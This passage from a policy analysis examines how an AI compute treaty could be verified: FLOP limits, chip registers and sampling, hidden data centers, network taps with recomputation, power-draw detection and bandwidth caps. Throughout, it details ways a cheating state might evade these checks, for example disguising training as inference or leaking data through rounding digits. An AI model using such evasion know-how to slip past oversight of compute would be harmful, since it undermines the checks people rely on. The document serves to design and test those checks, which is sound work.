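Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. The table applies that rate to a limit of 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the research continues and the limit stays the same.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the capability that first took 10^24 | Time on 16 H100s | Starting-year FLOP that a 10^24 run now matches |
|---|---|---|---|
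| 0 | 10^24 | 723 days | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 241 days | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 8.1 × 10^25 |

Early in the fifth year, a legal training run would match the capability of one that took 10^26 operations at the start. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the allowance of 16 unregistered chips to five after one year and to fewer than two after the next. Scher and colleagues warn that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

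The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024) and is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the underlying estimate, which is based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and gets a median gain of about tenfold a year, but the comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. At a twofold yearly gain, it would take more than six and a half years before a training run within a 10^24 limit could match today's 10^26 run, compared with two years at a tenfold gain.

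Algorithmic progress may also not follow a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. The gains were also far smaller in small training runs than in large ones. If that pattern holds at the scales a treaty would allow, a low compute limit would slow the algorithmic gains that undermine it. But one new design could bring several years' worth of progress at once, with little warning to whoever sets the limit.

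The MIRI draft restricts research and allows only approved techniques in any training run above 10^22 FLOP. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A government that benefits from a new algorithm could therefore let the lower limits lapse by withholding its consent.

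### Is there an equivalent of naval tonnage?

Shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, argued that the whole approach rests on a bad analogy. The naval powers of 1922 could limit battleships by weight, but the paper argued that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain," because counting a model's parameters (its weights) in a way that tracks capability is nearly impossible, and because a research program that complies with a treaty looks just like one that violates it. It concluded that the two governments should hold talks but not sign an agreement.

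The point about parameters is correct, but it doesn't apply to the four proposals with numerical limits, which limit operations and chip speed instead. Operations can be counted, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. MIRI says it would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers only discover what a model can do after training it, and by then it may be too late.

Compute is still an imperfect proxy for a model's ability. Better data or algorithms can make a model stronger than one that took more operations, and the relation between compute and ability is especially uncertain for post-training. Tonnage was also an imperfect proxy, since a ship's weight does not decide who wins a battle, but the relation between FLOP and ability changes much faster. If training efficiency triples every year, a limit fixed for ten years will end up permitting runs equivalent to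 about 59,000 times the original limit.

The R Street Institute's other reason, that training and inference use the same chips, is harder to dismiss. It means a FLOP limit is only as reliable as the methods for checking what declared chips are doing.

### Training that is hard to count

The simple formula assumes one building, one run and one kind of work. Modern training often breaks all three assumptions.

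Distributed training spreads a run over many sites connected by ordinary networks. The MIRI draft counted chips as a single cluster if they were housed together, worked together over a network, or shared connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any internet line outside a data center. Developers have usually needed much faster links. Newer methods need far less communication, and according to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents.

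MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that this opened a gap. An evader could spread thousands of chips across sites too small to register and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was connected to the others. The draft already prohibited this, but the prohibition gave inspectors no way to detect it. MIRI proposes also requiring registration for sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulations, this change nearly doubles the cost of cheating and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The evader would then need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians visiting them might report the operation. The simulations extrapolate from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, so the exact multiples are somewhat uncertain.

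A developer can also describe one big run as many small ones. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could report that as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP each. The compute count therefore has to carry over with the weights from one stage to the next, whatever the developer calls each stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a secure processor beside each chip attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The next processor adds its own work to the total and passes it on, which also avoids counting the same operations twice. Nobody has built this with the security a treaty would need.

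Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because a rule that counts only training updates can miss most of the compute. A model attempts many problems, another program grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, while a training update takes about six. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on its 30th attempt and then trains only on that attempt. If the attempts are equally long, generating them takes 60 units of compute and the update takes 6, so counting only the update would miss about 91 percent of the total.

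The sensible rule is to count all the computing that must happen before the weights can change, including grading. *Thomson* counts grading by adding the 32 chips that scored the model's outputs throughout each reinforcement-learning stage. The MIRI draft names reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run but does not list generating and grading outputs as steps, so negotiators would need to add them. They would also need a way to match these steps to the weight updates that use them, because generation and grading are both inference and can happen in a different building from the updates.

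Inference can also produce training data. A large model might write a trillion tokens of worked solutions for a smaller one to learn from. If the large model has 700 billion weights, writing that text takes about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds MIRI's limit before the smaller model starts training. If the agreement treats this as ordinary inference, none of those operations count toward the smaller model's total.

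It seems right to count the computation used to generate training data. But also counting the computation that trained the model that generated it would put almost every descendant of a frontier model over the limit, however little training its developer did. Text from unknown sources, such as chatbot answers copied from the web, is another problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends logging a digital fingerprint of all data that enters a cluster, so that auditors can later ask where it came from. The MIRI draft goes further and gives inspectors supervised access to all the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

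A limit on training compute doesn't cover inference that leaves the weights unchanged, yet a model can perform better by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that compensates with heavy inference. It also finds that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that one order of magnitude of inference compute substitutes for one or two of training compute. A developer who saves a factor of 100 in training would then need 10 to 100 times more compute every time the model runs. A limit on chips or FLOP/s would still constrain that, which is a good reason to have a capacity limit alongside a training limit.

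### New chips

All these rules depend on the parties knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this task into controlling the chips in monitored facilities, making sure new chips go there, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect new production to stay manageable even if the compute limit has to fall.

Governments would track each chip from the factory to a monitored facility. They would also presume that any transfer outside the agreement is forbidden, and would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. The few firms that dominate chipmaking are mostly outside the United States and China, so even an agreement between those two countries would need outside help.

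The MIRI draft would start with memory, processor fabrication and final assembly. Its rules are stricter for chipmaking machines than for chips. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for a few years, but a state that joined the agreement, built up its factories and then withdrew could make chips for many years. The Council could also cap annual production, leaving enough to replace old chips but not to build a stockpile.

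China's domestic chip industry complicates accounting for the chips. Inspectors would have to work inside Chinese plants that the United States has spent years trying to hold back, and Beijing would want equivalent access to production for American firms. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly build a plant for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. Building one secretly will become more feasible if falling compute requirements make simpler chips good enough, but they argue that the factory would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

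### Registered chips

The MIRI draft accounts for chips already in use by borrowing from earlier arms control agreements, in which parties exchanged lists of ships or missile sites. Each party would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Companies could keep their chips, and those in large data centers could stay where they are.

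A register is only useful if someone checks that the chips are still there. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ways to do this within about a year. They wrote for the US office that enforces export controls, but say the methods could also help monitor an international agreement. Checking shipping documents is cheap, but they rate its effectiveness as low because people can forge documents. Live video is better, but people can stage it, including with AI-generated footage. They rate in-person visits as highly effective but expensive, and visitors can still be fooled. A 2026 US indictment alleges that smugglers displayed non-working replica servers in place of real ones that had already gone to China.

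They also rate two newer methods highly. One measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Since the signal cannot travel faster than light, a quick enough answer shows that the chip is nearby. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. The method works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, and a capable adversary could interfere with the timing. The Chip Security Act, a US bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

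In the other method, an inspector picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has a day or two to ship those chips to a nearby office for examination. Data centers already replace faulty chips (about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study), so a few extra removals should not disrupt them much.

Inspectors can probably detect even a small diversion by asking to see a few hundred randomly chosen chips. Suppose a government has registered a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, to a hidden site. The chance that 300 random requests all miss the diverted chips is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of requesting at least one chip that the owner cannot easily produce. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the requested chips go to an American embassy or consulate, which Beijing would be very unlikely to accept for its own data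 centers. Two rivals would need a jointly staffed office, and probably two sets of timing servers.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules honestly at home. Sampling a chip register cannot find unregistered chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors' early focus on individual facilities contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

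### Undeclared sites

To reach its count, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a known owner, Epoch AI estimated total sales, mostly from company revenue, and divided them among buyers using financial disclosures and analysts' estimates. It did not track individual chips. The count also appears to be in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents and calls that roughly a quarter of the world total.

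Epoch AI's ownership data also does not cover where the chips are, and Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately. Its catalog of large data centers covers sites that house about 15 percent of the total. But most of the 4.5 million without a named owner are probably not secret. Many will belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, national laboratories and ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work could trace all but about a million of these, which would be a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

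Even a small fraction of a million H100-equivalents could quickly exceed some of the proposed limits, as the next table shows. The table is based on 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, the same assumptions as in the 16-chip example.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |
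| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 116 days | 3 years | 317 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can mostly detect sites of the two larger sizes in the table if nobody is hiding them, but that detection becomes much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

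Electricity use also makes large data centers easier to find than small ones. Only a few hundred to about 1,300 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so analysts could plausibly look at every one, along with the smelters, factories and cryptocurrency mines that draw similar amounts. At a tenth of a megawatt, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone have similar demand. Analysts would also need the suspected country's cooperation to get utility records.

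How much satellites can help therefore depends on the limit. To exceed a 10^27 limit, a cheater needs either a site big enough for satellites to see or several years. A container's worth of chips could exceed MIRI's 10^24 limit in four months. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably and says it did not give this consideration much weight. A low limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but it rules out much of the independent checking that would make a suspicious rival willing to sign.

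Governments would have to fill the gap with information from people and paperwork. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of firms that supply specialized data-center equipment, and inspecting suspect sites. They also suggest checking a declared data center's design against the actual building, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear facilities, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart add spies, whistleblowers and interviews. These sources also provide less information about smaller sites, which employ fewer people and buy less equipment.

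Deliberate concealment makes all of this worse, because a state could disguise a site or power it in ways that outsiders would struggle to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They call this range very uncertain because there is little public research on active concealment. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and legal or commercial obstacles to inspection.

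Small sites become more useful to a party that cheats as chips and algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart report that each year chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, that would cut the power needed for a given capability almost fivefold each year. Training that needs a 10-megawatt site now would need about 2 megawatts next year, below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

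However, if the parties track all new production, they have to deal with hidden chips only once, at the start, because no new chips can reach a secret site afterward. The hidden chips would then age and fail, although better algorithms could make the surviving ones more useful for a while. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but warn that this may change as governments recognize what is at stake. Long negotiations would give both sides time to hide chips, so it would make sense to start tracking production before they agree on a limit.

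## Checking what declared chips are doing

Suppose one of two rival governments has declared a monitored facility with 10,000 H100s, and inspectors have confirmed that the chips are there. Every three months, the government claims that these chips ran only inference, and no training above the limit. The other government won't take its word for that, but the first won't hand over its companies' models or their customers' conversations as proof.

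Baker and colleagues split the problem into verifying that the declared work happened as described and verifying that the chips did no other work. Inspectors need both checks because an operator who trains a forbidden model could either write false records to cover the time or keep no record of it. Finding undeclared sites is a separate job.

### From the declaration to the verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes such a check from start to finish. The operator first declares what its machines did by logging which model ran, when it ran, and which requests it answered. The detailed log stays in the building, and the rival government gets at most a list of labels, such as "answer to a request" or "file download".

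The log is of little use if the chips can exchange data by an unmonitored route, so the hardware must be sealed off. Inspectors check the cabling, guards record who enters and which devices they touch, and sensors monitor for radio or acoustic signals that could carry data out. Tamper-evident seals help, but Cankaya doesn't rely on them alone, because nobody knows all the ways a capable state could tamper with one.

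Inspectors then install network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. In an inference facility, each tap could cover a group of a few hundred chips and record the requests going in and the answers coming out. The links between chips within a group carry far more data, and Cankaya would leave them untapped at first.

The tap computes a hash of each batch of copied traffic, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work backward from the hash or find other data that match it. The rival government receives and stores only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. This arrangement, called a cryptographic commitment, fixes the operator's records without revealing them, so the operator can't rewrite them undetected after learning which ones the inspectors want.

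*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would do this for all traffic in and out of a data center, without requiring either side to trust a chip that the other made. The operator fears that the rival's tap will leak secrets along with the hashes, so a passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. To keep the operator from hiding messages in the timing or format of ordinary traffic, the gateway standardizes both. Where the format calls for random numbers, both sides contribute to them.

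They also calculated the cost of storing the records. In their worst case, a facility with 100,000 chips produces about 1,260 petabytes of output a year. Hard drives to hold it would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data center. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, because very short messages would be easy to guess from their hashes.

Weeks or months later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator must supply the data behind them. The data go into an isolated room at the operator's facility or, alternatively, at a shared neutral site. Computers there rerun each recorded request on the declared model and check whether the answer matches the recorded one, a process called recomputation. If it matches, the inspectors know that the declared model produces exactly that answer to that request, which is inference, not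 training.

At least three small clusters in the room repeat the calculation separately, one trusted by each government and one by a third party. Their operators withhold the recorded answer from the machines doing it, so that a compromised machine can't copy it. The clusters must agree before any result leaves the room, and both governments see the result, which can be as short as a pass or the hashes of the records that failed.

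An operator who can't produce the data behind a hash has failed the check outright. A recomputed answer that doesn't match is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false declaration or a hardware fault. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one side treated every fault as cheating. But it would deter little if the other side could blame every mismatch on a hardware fault. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand how an investigation would proceed and how much the operator must disclose at each stage.

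### Can anyone repeat a calculation exactly?

Exact recomputation is difficult with large models. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which can occasionally change a word in the answer. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the model among chips, and how many requests the chips are processing at once.

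According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), if an operator records these settings, an exact replay is possible, even with software that imitates the original chip. Of the settings Cankaya lists, only the number of simultaneous requests changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as a single integer. Cankaya demonstrated the method on a model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

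If inspectors must tolerate small differences in the last digits, an operator can also use those digits to carry hidden data past the taps. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining leak in their design and expect exact recomputation to reduce it toward zero.

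The claim also permits training below the limit, and inspectors can check those runs from a training transcript, which consists of the model's weights, saved at intervals, and the data and settings used in between. An inspector picks an interval and repeats the training from the earlier weights to see whether it produces the later ones. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) traces this idea, known as proof-of-learning, to a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues. It notes that random rechecks work well against lazy operators, since faking a proof takes at least as much effort as doing the work.

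A state hiding a forbidden run, though, may willingly make the extra effort. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data built to fool partial reruns as an unsolved research problem. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version of the rerun method for commercial customers, in which hashes show that nobody has altered the record and a numerical tolerance allows for rounding. Inspectors can recompute each block of training separately and so divide the work among many machines. But a transcript can show only that the declared training took place, not that the same chips did nothing else.

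A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator prove that a calculation was correct without putting its data into anyone else's computer. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose using such proofs for training in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They write that enforcement there still depends on self-reporting. For inference, Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself would take the chip less than a second. Even this may be tolerable because inspectors need only a sample, and one A100 could produce 3,000 such proofs in about four weeks.

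### How many records must inspectors check?

The arithmetic is the same as for random checks on registered chips. If a fraction p of the records is false, and inspectors recompute n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 10^15 useful operations per second each, the 10,000 chips would reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, or 1.3 percent of a 90-day period. If the operator covered those hours with false records, 300 random checks would have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

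Cankaya and colleagues point out that the required sample size doesn't depend on how much traffic the facility handles. In their example, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1 percent of records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do enough checking for a facility of any size.

That is true for a fixed percentage of false records, but the proposed treaties set their limits as a fixed number of operations. In a larger facility the same forbidden run takes up a smaller share of the records, so inspectors need a larger sample to find it. The table gives the chance of catching one run of 10^24 FLOP in a 90-day period, assuming that each record covers the same amount of computing and that every false record fails the check.

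| Chips at the facility | Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.13% | 32% | 72% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013% | 4% | 12% | 32% | 72% |

Ten times as many chips require ten times as many checks. This is still a small burden for a facility that size, and a higher limit reduces it further. But a sample size that looks large in a paper may be far too small for a very large site with a low limit.

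Cankaya argues that sampling suits this problem because a cheating government wants to stay hidden. Unlike an attacker who doesn't mind discovery, it can't try again after a failure, so it has to succeed every time. Cankaya draws on a theory from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Of these three factors, inspectors control only the chance of detection.

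### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Sampling records cannot reveal unrecorded work, so inspectors use compute accounting, which means adding up the declared work and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart say the aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation to have occurred.

The 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^24 operations needs about 278,000 chip-hours, so the operator must account for nearly 99 percent of the time to rule one out. If the operator explained only 95 percent, the remainder would be enough for almost four forbidden runs. A limit of 10^27 operations is much easier to check, since these chips would need about three years at full speed to reach it.

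A chip can be busy without working at full capacity, so counting hours isn't enough. While a model writes text, its chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, which leaves some of their arithmetic units idle. Cankaya would use the recomputed samples to estimate how much memory, bandwidth and arithmetic the declared work used, and compare this with the output. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to predict how efficiently a job could run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw.

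Power meters offer a separate estimate of the total. Lucid Computing, a startup that builds verification tools, is aiming to estimate an H100's computing from its power use with an error of at most 10 percent. Over 90 days, a 10 percent error on 10,000 chips amounts to 7.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly eight times MIRI's limit of 10^24. On its own, a power meter of that accuracy could support an agreement with a limit of 10^27 but not MIRI's. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites a related study that found much tighter bounds on hidden computing once the inspector could also rerun the declared work.

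Inspectors could also make hidden training harder to continue by having the machines' memory wiped, which would destroy the partly trained weights that a training run has to store. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments with this by the British hardware engineering firm Amodo. The machine fills its memory with data generated from a number chosen by the inspector, who then asks for the contents of random locations. The time limit is too short for the machine to regenerate the data, so it can answer only if it has kept the data in memory, which leaves no room for anything else.

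Scaling up from small tests, samdorey estimates that a wipe would take 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 servers without its disks, and about 24 hours with them. A daily wipe without disks would take 3 percent of the machine's time. Including the disks even once a week would take a seventh of its time. The wipe would also miss a small amount of memory, probably less than one gibibyte per system.

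### What power draw can show

Training repeats the same cycle of calculation and weight updates, so its power draw has a recognizable rhythm. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces from a single H200, a newer relative of the H100. The traces covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it.

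They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Detection stayed at 99 percent or higher against three of them, even when the software had never been trained on that disguise. According to Kimpson, the fourth lowered detection to between 48 and 88 percent, but a second test restored it to at least 98 percent.

In Kimpson's own experiment, published in November 2026, inspectors instead record a chip's current while it does the work the operator has declared, then raise an alarm whenever the current looks different. This way, they don't need to know what every disguised training run looks like. The idea appears in Scher and Thiergart's report, but Kimpson found no earlier study that had tried it with external sensors.

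The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe clamped to the power supply of one H200. The model had only 168 million weights. Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, some of which mixed it with declared inference, and the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, usually about three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours without hidden training.

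In April 2026, Ansari could find no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms. Kimpson's figure partly fills that gap, but most of those 8.8 hours were idle. The test day included less than half an hour of declared inference, so the true rate during inference could be as high as about six false alarms an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run would probably cause.

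An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared test programs that had nothing to do with AI kept the monitor's alarm on almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation.

The method is only as reliable as the first recordings. When these were incomplete or contaminated, the monitor sometimes raised constant alarms on honest work, so the inspector could at least tell that something was wrong. In other cases it missed the hidden training without any sign of trouble. Recordings from a single day also did not reliably represent other days. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with work they know is training.

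It is still uncertain whether these methods work for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a data center's total power draw in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), and Kimpson reports that their method detected training hidden in declared inference. But they generated all their power traces with a mathematical model rather than measuring a real facility.

### Slower links between chips

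A facility could also be built to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on bandwidth especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text but is too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training.

In Cankaya and colleagues' figures, each chip writes 2,000 tokens per second and each token takes up 200 bytes, so the group needs to send out about 51 megabytes per second. One full set of updates for a model with 70 billion weights is about 140 gigabytes, which would take around 46 minutes to send over that link. Ordinary training exchanges updates after every step, and each step takes seconds. Inspectors need access to the building to enforce the limit, but they don't need to look at any code.

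As with satellites and power meters, the value of limiting bandwidth between groups of chips depends on the size of the training compute limit. A single group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about 90 days without exchanging data with other groups, but it would need almost 250 years to reach 10^27. Training methods that exchange less data will also make the bandwidth limit less effective, so inspectors would have to tighten it or make the groups smaller as the methods improve.

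Chips that can do inference but not training would be better still. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that companies already sell chips specialized for inference. These would probably be inefficient at training, but a determined state might still manage to train on them.

### Six layers of evidence

Any of these methods might have a flaw that only one side knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

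| Layer | How it would work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a protected record of their own activity | Both governments trusting the chips' design and manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data exchanged between chips for comparison with the declared work | Taps that both sides have vetted, and no other route for the data |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power or similar signals, and trusted computers rerun some of the declared work | Secure installation, and good predictions of what each job should draw |
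| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | How many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff who can't lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals | Good access, and a willingness to act on evidence that others can't easily check |

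Suppose three verification layers each have a 70 percent chance of catching a violation. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. If a single weakness defeats all three, the chance stays at 30 percent. Adding layers helps only to the extent that their failures are independent, and it also adds false alarms.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems right when comparing the technical layers with the human ones. An engineer can report a secret training run even if the network taps fail. Layers within each group are less independent. Network taps and analog sensors both rely on the building's physical security and on trusted computers to analyze their data. Whistleblowing and interviews both become less effective if a government entrusts its secret project to a small, loyal team. Spies may do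 better, but they will also have trouble reaching such a team.

Checks that use security features in the chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error, and some of these features already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that processors in a data center can prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, runs a program in a protected part of the chip and lets others verify which program it is. H100s also have counters that track how many operations they perform.

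These features were designed for customers and engineers, not for two hostile states. Ansari notes that the H100's counters exist for debugging and rates them the weakest option against an adversary. *SPEX* counts four known vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's version of a protected area, in 2024 alone. China and the United States would also each have to believe that the other's chip companies had left no secret way into their chips. Cankaya doubts that this is achievable soon, because nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

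External devices partly avoid this problem because each side can bring its own and check the other's output. An intermediate option is a secure processor that could sit beside each chip and count its operations. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in a tamper-proof enclosure that could also compare the chip's memory with the declared work without showing inspectors what the memory contains.

### What has been built, and how long the rest would take

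Nobody had published results from a full check at a working data center by early December 2026. The power experiments each used one chip. The gateway that would hash a data center's traffic still exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while one cable at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues note that others have built comparable equipment that runs at that speed, and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

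Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, which tests whether a declared model produced an output and allows for small numerical differences. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written in summer 2026, describes the pilot but gives no results.

Lucid's project uses less hardware but is closer to real conditions. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to install two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute that runs ordinary work on its clusters. The equipment will check where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded. It will compare a signed list of jobs with measurements of power and network activity. Unlike Cankaya's system, it won't keep a full copy of the traffic,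 which makes it less intrusive but leaves less evidence for later recomputation.

The institute's security experts will attack the system, following a test plan that Lucid can't review beforehand, and will publish the results even if they are embarrassing. Lucid has allowed 18 months for this. The field lacks independent attacks more than anything else. A review by Amodo, which Lucid cites, found good progress on the underlying algorithms but rated physical security, tap installation and the security of recomputation servers as not on track. No one had begun testing recomputation against attackers.

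Estimated deployment times vary by method. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology. Cankaya gives design requirements rather than forecasts for equipment that monitors existing chips. It should take weeks or months to deploy and cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Scher and Thiergart judged that one version of the secure processor could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. For metering built into the chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, followed by about four more years before enough of the new chips are in use.

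Those times also hold only if methods tested on a few chips work on many thousands. Lucid calls the step from two servers to 100,000 chips unsolved, and says the hardest parts are handling so many devices and making sure each is properly installed. It describes its first system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Two governments that signed an agreement in 2027 would have to begin with guards, inspectors, informants and whatever taps they could install, and would probably need a limit high enough to tolerate large gaps in the accounts.

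## Model weights: what can be declared and what can be checked

A data center could pass every check on its chips and still hold a model its government had promised not to have. Storing weights uses no computing time, so compute accounting can't reveal them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Inspectors cannot count weights as they would count missiles. A missile is a physical object that takes a factory to build, but anyone who can read a weights file can make a perfect copy without leaving a trace on the original. Sending one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 11.6 days at 8 megabits per second. Inspectors who watch a government erase one copy therefore learn nothing about how many others exist.

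Governments could still make useful promises about weights, but some are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | Evidence that could support it | What the evidence would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a model | A registry entry with a hash of the weights, which inspectors can later compare with the file | Models that nobody declared |
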